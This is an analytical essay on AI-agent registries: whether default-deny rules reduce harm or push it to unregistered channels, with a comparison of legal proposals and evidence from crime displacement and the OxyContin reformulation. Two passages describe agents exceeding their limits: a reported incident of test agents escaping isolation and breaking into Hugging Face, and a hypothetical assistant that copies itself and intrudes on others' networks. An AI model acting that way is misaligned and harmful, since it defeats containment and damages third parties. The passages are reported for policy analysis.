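# Do Mandatory Registries for AI Agents Reduce Harm or Move It Out of Sight?

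## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying things, sending messages or running code, with limited human supervision. An agent registry is a record that others can consult, linking each agent's identifier to the person or company answerable for it. Governments and legal scholars have proposed such registries, and some proposals would also have shops, banks and platforms turn away unregistered agents. Supporters expect registries to reduce the harm that agents do, while critics expect much of that harm to move to places where nobody keeps a record.

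Suppose that a shop selling cameras online receives an order from an agent. The order carries a card number and a delivery address but no registration. The shop is the agent's counterparty, the general word for whoever deals with an agent, whether a shop, a bank, a platform or a cloud provider. Under a default-deny rule, counterparties refuse service to any agent that does not show a valid registration, so the shop turns the order down. Behind the agent is its principal, the person or company on whose behalf it acts and who is to answer for it. What the rule achieves depends on what the principal does next, and there are four possibilities:

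- The principal registers. The agent comes back with a valid identifier, the shop ships the camera, and if the card turns out to be stolen the police have somebody to look for.
- The principal stops. This can mean giving up the purchase or making it by hand. A fraudster who goes back to typing in orders is slower, but still a fraudster.
- The principal uses a false identity. Identity laundering means getting a valid registration through a false, stolen, bought or borrowed identity. One way is to pay a straw registrant, someone who registers the agent in their own name for another person's hidden use. The shop accepts the order, and the record leads to the wrong person.
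- The principal goes where nobody checks. That may be a shop abroad, a platform that ignores the rule, or even the same shop, if the agent can pass for a human customer. Any way of running or using an agent that does not pass through the registry is an unregistered channel.

The shop cannot tell most of these apart. An honest registration looks the same as a laundered one at the checkout, and when an agent never returns, its principal may have given up or gone elsewhere. Counts of registered agents or refused orders are therefore weak evidence about harm.

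Displacement occurs when a restriction causes a harmful activity to move to another channel, place or method. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, occurs when a measure reduces harm beyond the activity or place it targets. For example, a fraud ring that loses access to the largest shops may decide the remaining ones aren't worth the trouble and stop targeting shops altogether.

Some shops already refuse AI agents, but not because the agents are unregistered. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shopify let the same agent in (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now blocks agents by default on pages that carry advertisements (PYMNTS, 2026,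 *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*). These are private decisions about one product or a whole class of software, made partly for commercial reasons. A default-deny rule would make it a legal duty to refuse unregistered agents, and the principal could lift the refusal by registering the agent.

### Why agents are harder to trace than people

AI agents have no equivalent of the systems for identifying people, which developed alongside trade and cities. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists the registration of births and deaths, social security numbers and driving licences, and points out that even credit rating agencies could not work without such systems.

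Building a registry for AI agents is harder than extending the human version, because agents can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will" (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). *How to Count AIs*, the source of that description, gives an invented example set in 2030. A user lets an assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model, while a cluster of small, cheap agents probes the router and surveys nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been piggybacking on others, including a defence contractor's. By then the small agents no longer exist, and the trail leads to one agent that authorised a routing and that nobody claims.

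Parts of this are already ordinary. The developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted that stopping a harmful agent may require stopping its sub-agents too, and that there was a lack of methods for detecting when an agent had created one. A registry that lists only the parent agent would miss its sub-agents unless each carried a link back to it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests such a link. In its example, an agent running an influence campaign creates many descendants, each aimed at a single person, and an investigator who catches one can follow its identifier to the original agent.

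It is also unclear what the identifier should attach to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes engineers at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, discussing how a piece of software differs from one running instance of it. *IDs for AI Systems* attaches the identifier to the instance, roughly one user's session with a system, because two sessions with the same system can behave quite differently. A user may have given one of them harmful instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked it.

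Arbel and colleagues observe that anyone who uses agents risks liability, so even honest principals would prefer, other things equal, that their agents' actions be hard to trace to them. They add that starting a fresh copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. The figure is rhetorical, but the comparison explains much of the appeal of registration. If every agent needs a verified human or company behind it, a principal who wants to hide must steal, borrow or fabricate an identity instead of just starting a new copy. How hard that is depends on the price of a stolen or borrowed identity.

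### Identification, registration and licensing

People in this debate tend to confuse identification, registration and licensing. Identification is finding out who is behind an agent, registration is recording that information, and licensing is permission that depends on meeting a standard. In driving, for example, a witness who recognises the driver identifies them, the vehicle register links the number plate to a keeper, and the driving licence shows that its holder passed a test.

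Any of them can exist without the others. The camera shop may be able to identify its customer from the card and the delivery address, without a registry. A register can also be accurate but no help in finding a principal. The EU's AI register records a system's existence and its provider, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The provider is usually not the person who sent a particular agent to the shop. Registration can also require more or less information. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by Werbach, modelled on corporate law, in which a basic tier gives the agent a unique identifier and a standard tier adds its function, the responsible deployer, its access to data and its degree of autonomy.

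Licensing raises a separate question, whether the agent is fit for the job. Arbel and colleagues imagine licences for agents in cybersecurity, finance or medicine, and note that a regulator could not enforce them without tying each agent to a provider. But a registry that only identifies agents does nothing to make them competent or safe, and should not get credit for the benefits of a licence. Flanagan similarly points out that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it, and that a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has authority without learning who gave it.

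Revocation means cancelling an agent's registration, after which counterparties should refuse to deal with the agent. If an authority can revoke registration for bad conduct, registration becomes more like licensing, because staying on the register is then a kind of permission, even if joining it required only a name.

### Default-deny and the milder schemes

A disclosure-only scheme requires an agent to reveal only that it is an AI. The EU's AI Act includes such a duty. Chan and colleagues note in *IDs for AI Systems* that people who know they are dealing with an AI system may still not know which one. The camera shop would learn that its customer was software, but it could still ship the camera.

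Under a voluntary scheme, principals can choose whether to register, and counterparties can choose whether registration matters to them. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register an "agent code". In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Other proposals fall between voluntary and mandatory registration. For example, *IDs for AI Systems* proposes that financial services could limit how fast agents without an ID make requests, but says these agents should still get access.

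Voluntary schemes sometimes become standard across a field. *IDs for AI Systems* describes how the certificates that let a browser confirm a website's identity became the norm without central enforcement, because their security benefits became widely known and browsers and search engines pushed for them. Arbel and colleagues doubt that agents will follow the same path. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose a counterparty and had no chance to ask for credentials. Some agents will present false credentials. A money launderer and the business that serves the launderer may both prefer anonymity, and other businesses will skip the check to save money and then plead ignorance. Most sites and visitors gained from certificate checks, so the precedent is weakest where neither side wants a check. This is an argument for compulsion, but also a reason to expect resistance to it in those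 dealings.

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law require agents to carry registration and businesses to verify it, and they compare the duty to verify to banking. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and some other businesses to verify who their customers are, tying transactions to identifiable people so that investigators can detect money laundering and fraud. A known side effect of such duties is de-risking, where businesses refuse or drop whole classes of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. A small shop that found agent checks too expensive could likewise refuse every agent, registered or not.

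The banking comparison assumes that a gatekeeper exists. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No company controls access to the downloaded model, so nobody can insist on registration before the agent starts work. A counterparty may still refuse an unregistered agent later, when it tries to buy something or open an account, but an agent that sends threatening messages or probes other people's computers may never deal with a counterparty that checks registration.

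### The two claims

The case for registries rests on tracing and deterrence. If a registry links an agent's actions to a principal, victims know whom to sue and prosecutors know whom to charge. Principals who expect this will take more care in instructing and supervising their agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) argues that when malicious users cause harm, enforcers will need some way to identify them and hold them accountable. A registry can work even if some people evade it, but for enough people, hiding must be more trouble than the harmful act is worth.

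Critics reply that a registry binds only people who obey the law. Someone planning a fraud can download a model, buy an identity or find a platform in another country, while the honest majority fill in forms and give up some privacy. Flanagan gives examples of what an agent's activity could reveal about its user, such as a disability, a medical condition or a search for new work that current clients should not hear about. Experts have warned that Estonia's plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Arbel and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's worry that companies run by algorithms will move to the least regulated jurisdictions. They propose imposing the rules at chokepoints, such as access to American markets and to computing power.

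Much of this disagreement seems to arise because the two sides have different principals in mind. Arbel and colleagues trace harm to malicious users, careless users, and agents that pursue goals nobody gave them. Careless principals have little reason to evade registration, so supporters are probably right about the harm they cause. Professional fraudsters have a strong reason to evade it, so critics have the stronger case there unless false identities are expensive and unregistered channels are poor substitutes. When an agent goes wrong on its own, a registry can help someone find the person able to shut it down, but fear of liability can influence only the principal, who may not have seen the problem coming.

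Identifying an agent's principal also does not guarantee a remedy. Arbel and colleagues, who favour a registry, concede that a principal may be abroad, dead, hard to find or too poor to pay damages.

### Where the evidence comes from

As of early December 2026, no general default-deny registry for AI agents appears to be in force anywhere, so nobody has measured how one affects harm. Agents are also new as customers. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a company that sells verification of shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days in 2026, though agents were still a small share of total traffic. Most of the evidence therefore has to come by analogy from registries of other things.

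Comparing vehicles with drones is useful because they differ in how easily an onlooker can check their registration in use. A pedestrian can read a car's number plate but not the mark on a small drone overhead. Firearms are relevant to substitution, because a person who cannot or will not register one gun may find or make another, much as a principal might replace a commercial agent with an open-weight model. SIM cards raise the question of whether the name on the record belongs to the person holding the phone. Banking shows what private businesses do once the law makes them gatekeepers, including whom they stop serving.

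All of these comparisons are loose, because an AI agent can copy itself, delete the copies before anyone checks their registration, and decide to enlist other agents, none of which a car or SIM card can do. Findings about how people respond to a registration duty, by complying, lying or going elsewhere, should apply to agents better than findings that depend on the registered object being slow to duplicate.

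## Reading the rule: who must register, who must check, and what happens to the rest

Lawmakers and scholars use the word "registry" for rules that would affect the camera shop in quite different ways. Some would make the shop liable for serving an unregistered agent, others would only allow a refusal, and several would change nothing at its checkout. Five questions help to tell these rules apart:

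- Who has to register: the agent, its principal or the company that supplies it?
- What does the record contain, and does it lead to the principal?
- Who has to check the record, and what happens to a business that doesn't?
- What does an unregistered agent lose?
- Which agents and services does the rule exempt or fail to cover?

A rule can require every agent to register without being default-deny, meaning that shops must refuse unregistered agents. If shops may serve anyone they like, a fraudster who ignores the rule can still buy a camera. The first thing to look for is therefore a duty to check registration, which most current texts lack.

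### Schemes that oblige businesses to check

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a public register for AI agents modeled on company registration. A company that does business in a US state has to give a name and address for receiving legal papers, so people can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. What an agent's record should contain depends on who is liable. If the law makes the user or the developer liable for everything an agent does, the record has to lead to that user or developer. If agents themselves become able to own property and be sued, the record has to identify the agent and its assets. Hadfield thinks private registers are not enough, because they govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction, which leaves out bystanders harmed by an agent.

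Compulsory checking would also turn the register into what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". An authority could revoke an agent's registration if it found that the agent was breaking the law or that its training fell short of a required standard. The agent could then no longer earn or spend money for its principal. This would give developers and principals a reason to train agents properly and keep them within the law.

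Revocation cuts an agent off from businesses but leaves the software running. It can end a series of fraudulent camera orders, but it can't stop an agent that needs no counterparty. A shop that checks an agent once and stores the answer will go on serving it after revocation, so the law would have to set how often shops must check. And if the principal can register a new copy the next day, revoking the old registration has little effect, so the authority would need the power to bar principals as well as agents.

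Hadfield also proposes a separate register for the most advanced AI models. Commercial buyers of those models would face penalties for failing to check. For agents, Hadfield describes a legal obligation on counterparties but no penalty.

Arbel and colleagues do attach penalties. They would register A-corps, or algorithmic corporations, which are companies that people own and AI agents run. An A-corp can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A national register would list each A-corp, its owners and its public keys, which are codes that anyone can use to check a digital signature. An agent ordering a camera would sign the order with a matching private key, and the shop's software would check the signature against the register. They expect each check to take roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. The register could also state the limits of an agent's authority. If the limit were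 $10,000, a larger order would fail, as a card payment does when it exceeds the customer's credit.

The shop would know which A-corp was buying but would not normally learn who owned it, much as a merchant sees that a card is valid while the bank keeps the customer's details. Investigators could obtain the owner's name later.

A-corps also avoid the problem of counting copies. An agent that makes seventeen copies of itself would not have to register any of them. It would give each copy a digital token with its own limits, so that one copy could look at network settings and another could spend up to $100. Whatever a copy did with its token would legally be the act of the A-corp. This works well as long as the copies use their tokens, because anything a copy does without one can't be traced to the A-corp.

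The duty to register would eventually cover agents that take economically significant actions. A business that failed to verify a registration might become jointly liable, so the camera shop could have to pay for a fraud it did not commit. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and presenting a false credential could be a crime. There is also a lighter version for areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving, under which the camera shop would probably have no duty to check.

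Under the proposal, the owners of an A-corp would normally have limited liability, which weakens their incentive to take care. They could lose what they had put into the company but not their other assets. Courts could reach those assets if the owners had underfunded the company or used it to hide fraud. The proposal leaves room for stricter liability if experience calls for it. As it stands, though, a victim could trace an agent to its company and find that the company has very few assets.

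According to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), Argentina's Congress is considering a proposal from President Javier Milei for companies of this type, and Delaware introduced one for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. Creating such companies is a separate step from requiring shops to ask for them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the broadest duty to register, covering every agent engaged in "consequential activity" and the data it works on. The paper recommends registration at creation, because an agent that registers later has no record of who authorised its earlier acts. Organisations would refuse to provide computing power, payment or data to unregistered agents. The paper promotes its authors' own technical system, which is a reason to discount some of its confidence, but it acknowledges that registration would not stop an agent from breaking into a device. It also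 accepts that the protection depends on how many agents register, and argues for starting early for that reason.

All of these proposals depend on a business knowing when its customer is an agent. Arbel and colleagues would keep today's rules for people who buy things for themselves, so an agent that passes for a person never has to show a credential. Lawmakers would then have to decide when the business is at fault. A business that is liable only for agents it knew about has a reason not to look. If it is liable regardless, it will make every customer prove that they are human, and Hadfield and colleagues list that kind of friction among the drawbacks of agent IDs. Lawmakers could ask what the business should reasonably have noticed, but the answer will keep changing as agents get better at imitating people.

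### Registration in exchange for a benefit

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes incentives for registering agents. The lower tiers record an agent's identifier and function. Full registration requires a surety bond (money pledged in advance to cover claims) and a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read. Principals who register beyond the basic tier would get legal protections, including limited liability, which courts could set aside in cases of abuse. Werbach expects the records to make insurance for agents possible, and the insurance to keep people registering without a government mandate.

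An unregistered agent would lose the protections but could still buy the camera. Limited liability gives a company a reason to register if it worries about being sued over its agent's mistakes, but it offers much less to someone planning a fraud, who hopes never to be found.

The US Senate discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) instead offers access to large platforms in return for registration. Users could appoint an agent to shop, post and manage settings on any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, and the platform would have to provide an interface for it. Before an agent used that interface, its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a competition measure, meant to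 stop dominant platforms from shutting out other companies' agents.

The register would list providers. Someone who gets a shopping agent from a company would not appear on it, so an investigator could identify the company but would still have to ask who the customer was. People who run their own agents count as providers and would have to register, so only their records would lead directly to the principal.

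The draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own declaration that it complies. The FTC or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. Access seems to begin before the evaluation does, so a dishonest provider could have almost six months of access. The draft also requires agents to keep real-time records of what they do, but to show them only to the user, who can have them deleted. This protects an honest user's privacy but is a serious weakness if the user is the fraudster. The rule on sub-agents is stricter. An agent may hand its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the new agent takes on the same duties.

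A platform "may" deny access to an unregistered provider's agents, but need not. The same applies after the FTC strikes a provider off, so Hadfield's off-switch would work only where the platform chose to act on the removal. Platforms would still have a practical reason to refuse unregistered agents. To turn away a registered agent on security grounds, a platform must report the refusal to the FTC, explain it, give the provider time to fix the problem (14 days in the draft) and face a possible appeal. None of this applies to unregistered agents, so a platform that prefers to keep outside agents away, as Amazon did with Muse, could easily refuse them. The largest platforms could choose something close to default-deny.

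Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the introduced version is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate "door" built for them, and does not deal with agents that take control of a user's browser and act as the user. Such an agent logs in with the user's account and bypasses the interface that requires registration. This is probably the easiest way for a principal to avoid the register.

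### Schemes that leave checking to choice

In August 2026, twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators met to design infrastructure for agents. In the design Hadfield and colleagues describe, an agent would register with a third party, which would tie it to a principal and issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". The identifier would work like a number plate: a camera shop dealing with the agent could not read a name from it but could ask the registry to trace the agent.

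"Pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, which protects privacy because shops cannot combine their records to track a customer. But when one shop bans an agent for fraud, the next shop sees a new identifier, and only the registry can link the two.

The agent could also have a profile that names its principal, provider and underlying models and states what it is authorised to do. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts and release them only through legal process. Under this design, the shop may ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. Hadfield and colleagues say companies could start without new law. They also suggest stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. If banks and laboratories had to enforce these requirements, the scheme would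 be default-deny in a few risky areas and voluntary elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues are wary of making the requirements for payments too strict, partly because agents might turn to cryptocurrency.

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, also leaves most of the decision to the service. It suggests that financial services let in agents without an ID but slow them down, which would inconvenience fraudsters who need thousands of attempts more than those who need a single good one.

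Estonia's agent code is voluntary, with the choice left to the principal, and in its narrowed form it covers one agent per individual. If someone runs several agents and only one has a code, the register does not show the others. If they all use the same code, it no longer shows which agent did what. Critics of the plan include Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company. Shops also have no reason to be suspicious of an agent without a code while few agents carry one.

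China's notice of 6 November 2026 covers devices with preinstalled agents. It requires testing but says only that agents "should" carry an identity code. The testing requirement is closer to a product standard than to a registry, and it presumably wouldn't cover agents that owners install later.

The EU's database of AI systems is compulsory but narrow. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that providers must register any system on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses before putting it on the market, even if they judge that the particular system is not high-risk. Most agents, including shopping agents, probably fall outside the list, and the camera shop would have no reason to check the database.

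Another US bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals with agents inside organisations. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in September 2026. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to write standards and guidelines on agents for organisations. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) says the bill aims to help businesses and federal agencies detect and stop dangerous agents on their own networks. The news site Forkast reports that the bill relies on inventories, logs and verification, and that compliance would be mandatory only for new federal contractors. A company's inventory of its own agents could be very useful after an accident, but it is an agent registry only if outsiders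 can consult it.

### How close each scheme comes to default-deny

The table gives each scheme's answers to the five questions, starting with those closest to default-deny.

| Scheme | Who or what registers | What the record holds | Who must check | What an unregistered agent loses | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbel and colleagues, full version | The A-corp | Owners, keys, limits of authority | Businesses, which may share liability if they don't | Legitimate trade and finance | People acting for themselves; agents that pass for people |
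| Hadfield | The agent | Whoever is legally answerable | Counterparties | Dealings with businesses | Agents that need no counterparty |
| *Law at the Speed of AI* | The agent and its data | Responsible person, scope of authority | Participating organisations | Computing power, payment and data from them | Organisations that have not joined |
| AI AGENT Act, discussion draft | The provider, including people who run their own agent | The provider and its compliance | Nobody, but large platforms may refuse | Guaranteed access to large platforms | Smaller platforms; agents using the user's browser |
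| Hadfield and colleagues | The agent, tied to a principal | Pseudonymous identifier, optional profile | Nobody, except perhaps in risky areas | Whatever each counterparty decides | Agents whose counterparties don't ask |
| *IDs for AI Systems* | Each session with a system | Identifier, links to parent agents | Nobody | Perhaps speed, but not access | Services that don't ask |
| Werbach | The agent, in one of three tiers | Identifier, with more in higher tiers | Nobody | Legal protections | Anyone who declines to join |
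| Estonia's agent code | One agent per individual | Agent code | Nobody | Only the use of a code | Further agents; anyone who declines |
| EU database | Providers of listed systems | The system and its provider | No general duty on counterparties | Lawful sale in the EU | Probably most agents |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations list their own agents | Inventories and logs | The organisation itself | Possibly its place on that network | All but new federal contractors |

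Only the scholars' proposals in the first three rows require refusal. Among the government schemes, S. 5051 comes closest, but it relies on platforms choosing to refuse. None of these governments has yet proposed a default-deny rule, though objections to such rules may still apply to what large platforms would do under S. 5051.

Congress could cover some of what the AI AGENT Act now leaves out by lowering the threshold of 50 million customers, or by extending the Act to any software that acts for a user, whichever interface it uses. The second change would require browser agents to register, although platforms would still have to detect the ones that didn't.

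Rewording the rule would not make a registry effective against an agent that breaks into a system instead of requesting access. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack. Warner cited the incident when introducing S. 5051, and the firm thinks it shows the relevance of FTC registration. The connection is weak, because the agents were not shopping for anyone and did not ask Hugging Face for access. OpenAI identified them as its own without a registry. Warner's companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, addresses the failure much more directly by requiring secure testing of advanced models before release.

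## Estimating whether harm falls or moves

Even a well-drafted default-deny rule can raise total harm if the principals who avoid it do more damage in their new channel than in the old one. Whether this happens depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured for AI agents. Writing them down still shows how much avoidance it would take for a rule to increase harm, and which guesses matter most.

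### A simple test

Take all the risky uses of agents that a rule targets, and suppose for now that each does the same amount of harm. Once the rule is in force, each use goes one of three ways:

- A share s stops.
- A share r registers and becomes safer by a fraction e, perhaps because the principal supervises the agent more closely.
- A share d moves to an unregistered channel, where each use does m times as much harm as before.

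The shares add up to 1. Uses that stop do no harm, registered uses do r(1 − e) and displaced uses do dm, so harm after the rule, relative to harm before it, is

r(1 − e) + dm

The rule helps when this is less than 1. Writing 1 as s + r + d, cancelling r and rearranging gives

d(m − 1) < s + re

The left side is the extra harm that displaced uses cause in their new channel. The right side is the harm the rule removes by stopping some uses and making others safer.

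Suppose there are 1,000 risky uses, each doing one unit of harm. After the rule, 300 stop, 500 register and become 20% safer, and 200 move (s = 0.3, r = 0.5, e = 0.2, d = 0.2). The result then depends on m:

| m | Harm from registered uses | Harm from displaced uses | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 600 | −40% |
| 1.5 | 400 | 300 | 700 | −30% |
| 3 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | None |
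| 4 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | +20% |

A rule that displaces few uses can reduce total harm even if those uses become much more harmful. If only 5% of uses move, while 30% stop and 65% register with the same gain in safety, total harm stays the same at m = 9.6. If 50% move, 20% stop and 30% register, it stays the same at about m = 1.5.

For agents, m could be high because an unregistered agent may run without its developer's safety controls, and no authority can cut it off by revoking its registration. But m could also be below 1 if the channel offers weaker models or reaches fewer shops, in which case even displacement reduces harm.

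Principals who register under false identities still count toward r, because their agents pass through the registry, but they lower e. If 50 of the 500 registered uses are under false identities and are no safer than before, the average e falls from 0.2 to 0.18. It falls further if shops trust registration enough to drop their other fraud checks, because an agent registered under a false identity can then do more harm than it did before the rule.

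The test assumes that the number of risky uses stays the same. But a rule might also deter fraudsters it doesn't cover (a diffusion of benefits), or the unregistered channel might grow and attract people who would otherwise never have used it. Anyone applying the test can add either effect as a separate term. In the example with m = 1.5, newcomers who did as much harm as 300 of the original uses would cancel the gain. The test also ignores the good the agents were doing, so a rule can pass it and still sacrifice benefits that outweigh the harm it prevents.

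### Why averages mislead

The least realistic assumption is that every use does the same harm. Suppose instead that a fraud ring runs 10 of the 1,000 uses and these cause 90% of the harm, while the other 990 belong to careless people whose agents occasionally place a wrong order. If the rule makes all 990 perfectly safe but doesn't change the other ten, it cuts harm by only 10%. If the ten also move to a channel where they do 20% more harm, total harm rises by 8%.

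The formula still works if s, r and d stand for shares of harm instead of shares of uses. In this example d would be 0.9, not 0.01, and the rule would backfire at any m above about 1.11.

Nobody knows how concentrated the harm from agents is, but ordinary crime is heavily concentrated. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) cites research suggesting that small places, such as particular street corners, generate half of all criminal events. Police forces therefore send officers to those places. If harm from agents is similarly concentrated, a rule that could reach the ten most harmful uses would need to do little else, which would favor strict checks in a few risky areas over light checks everywhere.

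### What criminologists have found

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly by checking whether making crime harder to commit in one place raises it nearby. The evidence suggests that it often doesn't, contrary to what many people assume.

Guerette and Bowers published the best-known count of displacement and diffusion in 2009. They reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as better locks or lighting that make a crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, 102 of more than 200 evaluations looked for displacement or diffusion, and these contained 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

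The percentages show how often reviewers saw a pattern consistent with displacement, not how much crime moved, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using them only as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers could estimate how much crime moved in 13 of the studies. Where crime did move, the amount was usually smaller than the amount the measure had prevented.

Later meta-analyses, which pool the size of effects across studies, mostly agree. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) pooled 16 studies of policing focused on particular areas and found that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of hot spots policing, 27 of them randomised. These studies included 78 tests, 62 of which showed notable falls in crime or disorder, and the surrounding areas tended to benefit too. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*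 (2014) reviewed 43 studies of larger areas and found that displacement was uncommon there as well.

Preventing a crime in one place does not always move it to another, partly because moving takes effort. Burglars know some streets much better than others, and an unfamiliar target may turn out to be worse. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary.

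Evidence from Bogotá is less encouraging. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) studied more intensive policing and city services there and found that, in most cases, crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. Property crime seemed to move most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. The 2019 working paper ruled out a total fall in crime of more than 2–3%.

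Blattman and colleagues suggest that people with a sustained motive go elsewhere, while people who act on impulse do not. If the same is true of people who use AI agents, professional fraudsters will account for most displaced uses. If they also cause most of the harm, much of it could move even when the average rate of displacement is low.

These findings may also transfer poorly to software because most of the studies covered only nearby streets for a short time. A principal can switch to a server on another continent as easily as to one next door.

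Evading a registry is also more like changing targets or methods than moving to another street, and researchers have studied those changes much less. Only 14% of the observations that Guerette and Bowers collected concerned a change of target, but a third of those showed one. The studies of changed methods were generally too weak to support an estimate. A partial exception is Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield's 2004 evaluation of gates that closed off the alleys behind houses. Burglars broke in more often at the front, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

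A way around a registry can also spread further than a burglar's discovery of an unlocked window, because a fraudster can turn it into software that thousands of others use the same day. The fraudster's customers would still have to find that software, trust it and hope that shops accept the agent, so some of the effort that discourages burglars would remain.

### When the substitute is worse: OxyContin

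Restrictions on other products may be a closer comparison than hot spots policing, which makes crime riskier in a particular place, because a registry makes a product harder to use anonymously. One of the best-studied examples is a change to OxyContin, a prescription painkiller that slowly releases the opioid oxycodone. People could get the full dose at once by crushing the pill. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with a version that was hard to crush.

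*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. By that measure the change worked, but many users could turn to heroin instead.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used monthly death records to estimate when heroin deaths began to climb. They tested every month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point, and September 2010, one month after the reformulation, fit best. To check whether something had disrupted the whole opioid market, they looked at seven other prescription opioids and found no significant downturn in any of them in the same quarter.

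They also compared states and found that heroin deaths rose most where oxycodone use had been high and heroin was already easy to get. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall in those states. Where oxycodone use had been high but heroin was scarcer, combined deaths grew more slowly after the change. Nationally, the data were consistent with one additional heroin death for every prescription opioid death prevented.

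Alpert and colleagues reached a similar result with a different comparison, ranking states by how many people had misused OxyContin before 2010. Heroin deaths followed nearly identical paths in high-misuse and low-misuse states until the pill changed, then rose faster in the high-misuse states. They attributed up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill, and found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

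These studies also allow rough guesses at d and m. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which 33% had replaced it with other drugs and only 3% had stopped using drugs. Of those who had replaced it, 70% had switched to heroin, so d was about 0.23. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15% of people who use pain medicines recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users, which would make m about 3.3.

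Neither guess is reliable. The survey covered people in drug treatment, who are not typical users. Those who switched to heroin may already have been at higher risk. Surveys also miss many heroin users, which makes heroin look deadlier per user than it is. Even so, an m of around 3 is evidently possible when a more dangerous substitute is available.

The results looked worse when *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the comparison between states to 2017. Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling the rate they would have expected without it.

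Their explanation is that demand for illegal opioids grew and suppliers responded by adding fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. Fentanyl also got into the cocaine supply, where it may have killed people who had never misused a prescription pill. In the formula, m rose over time and the channel attracted newcomers. The national figures are less secure than the comparison between states because they extrapolate to a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse.

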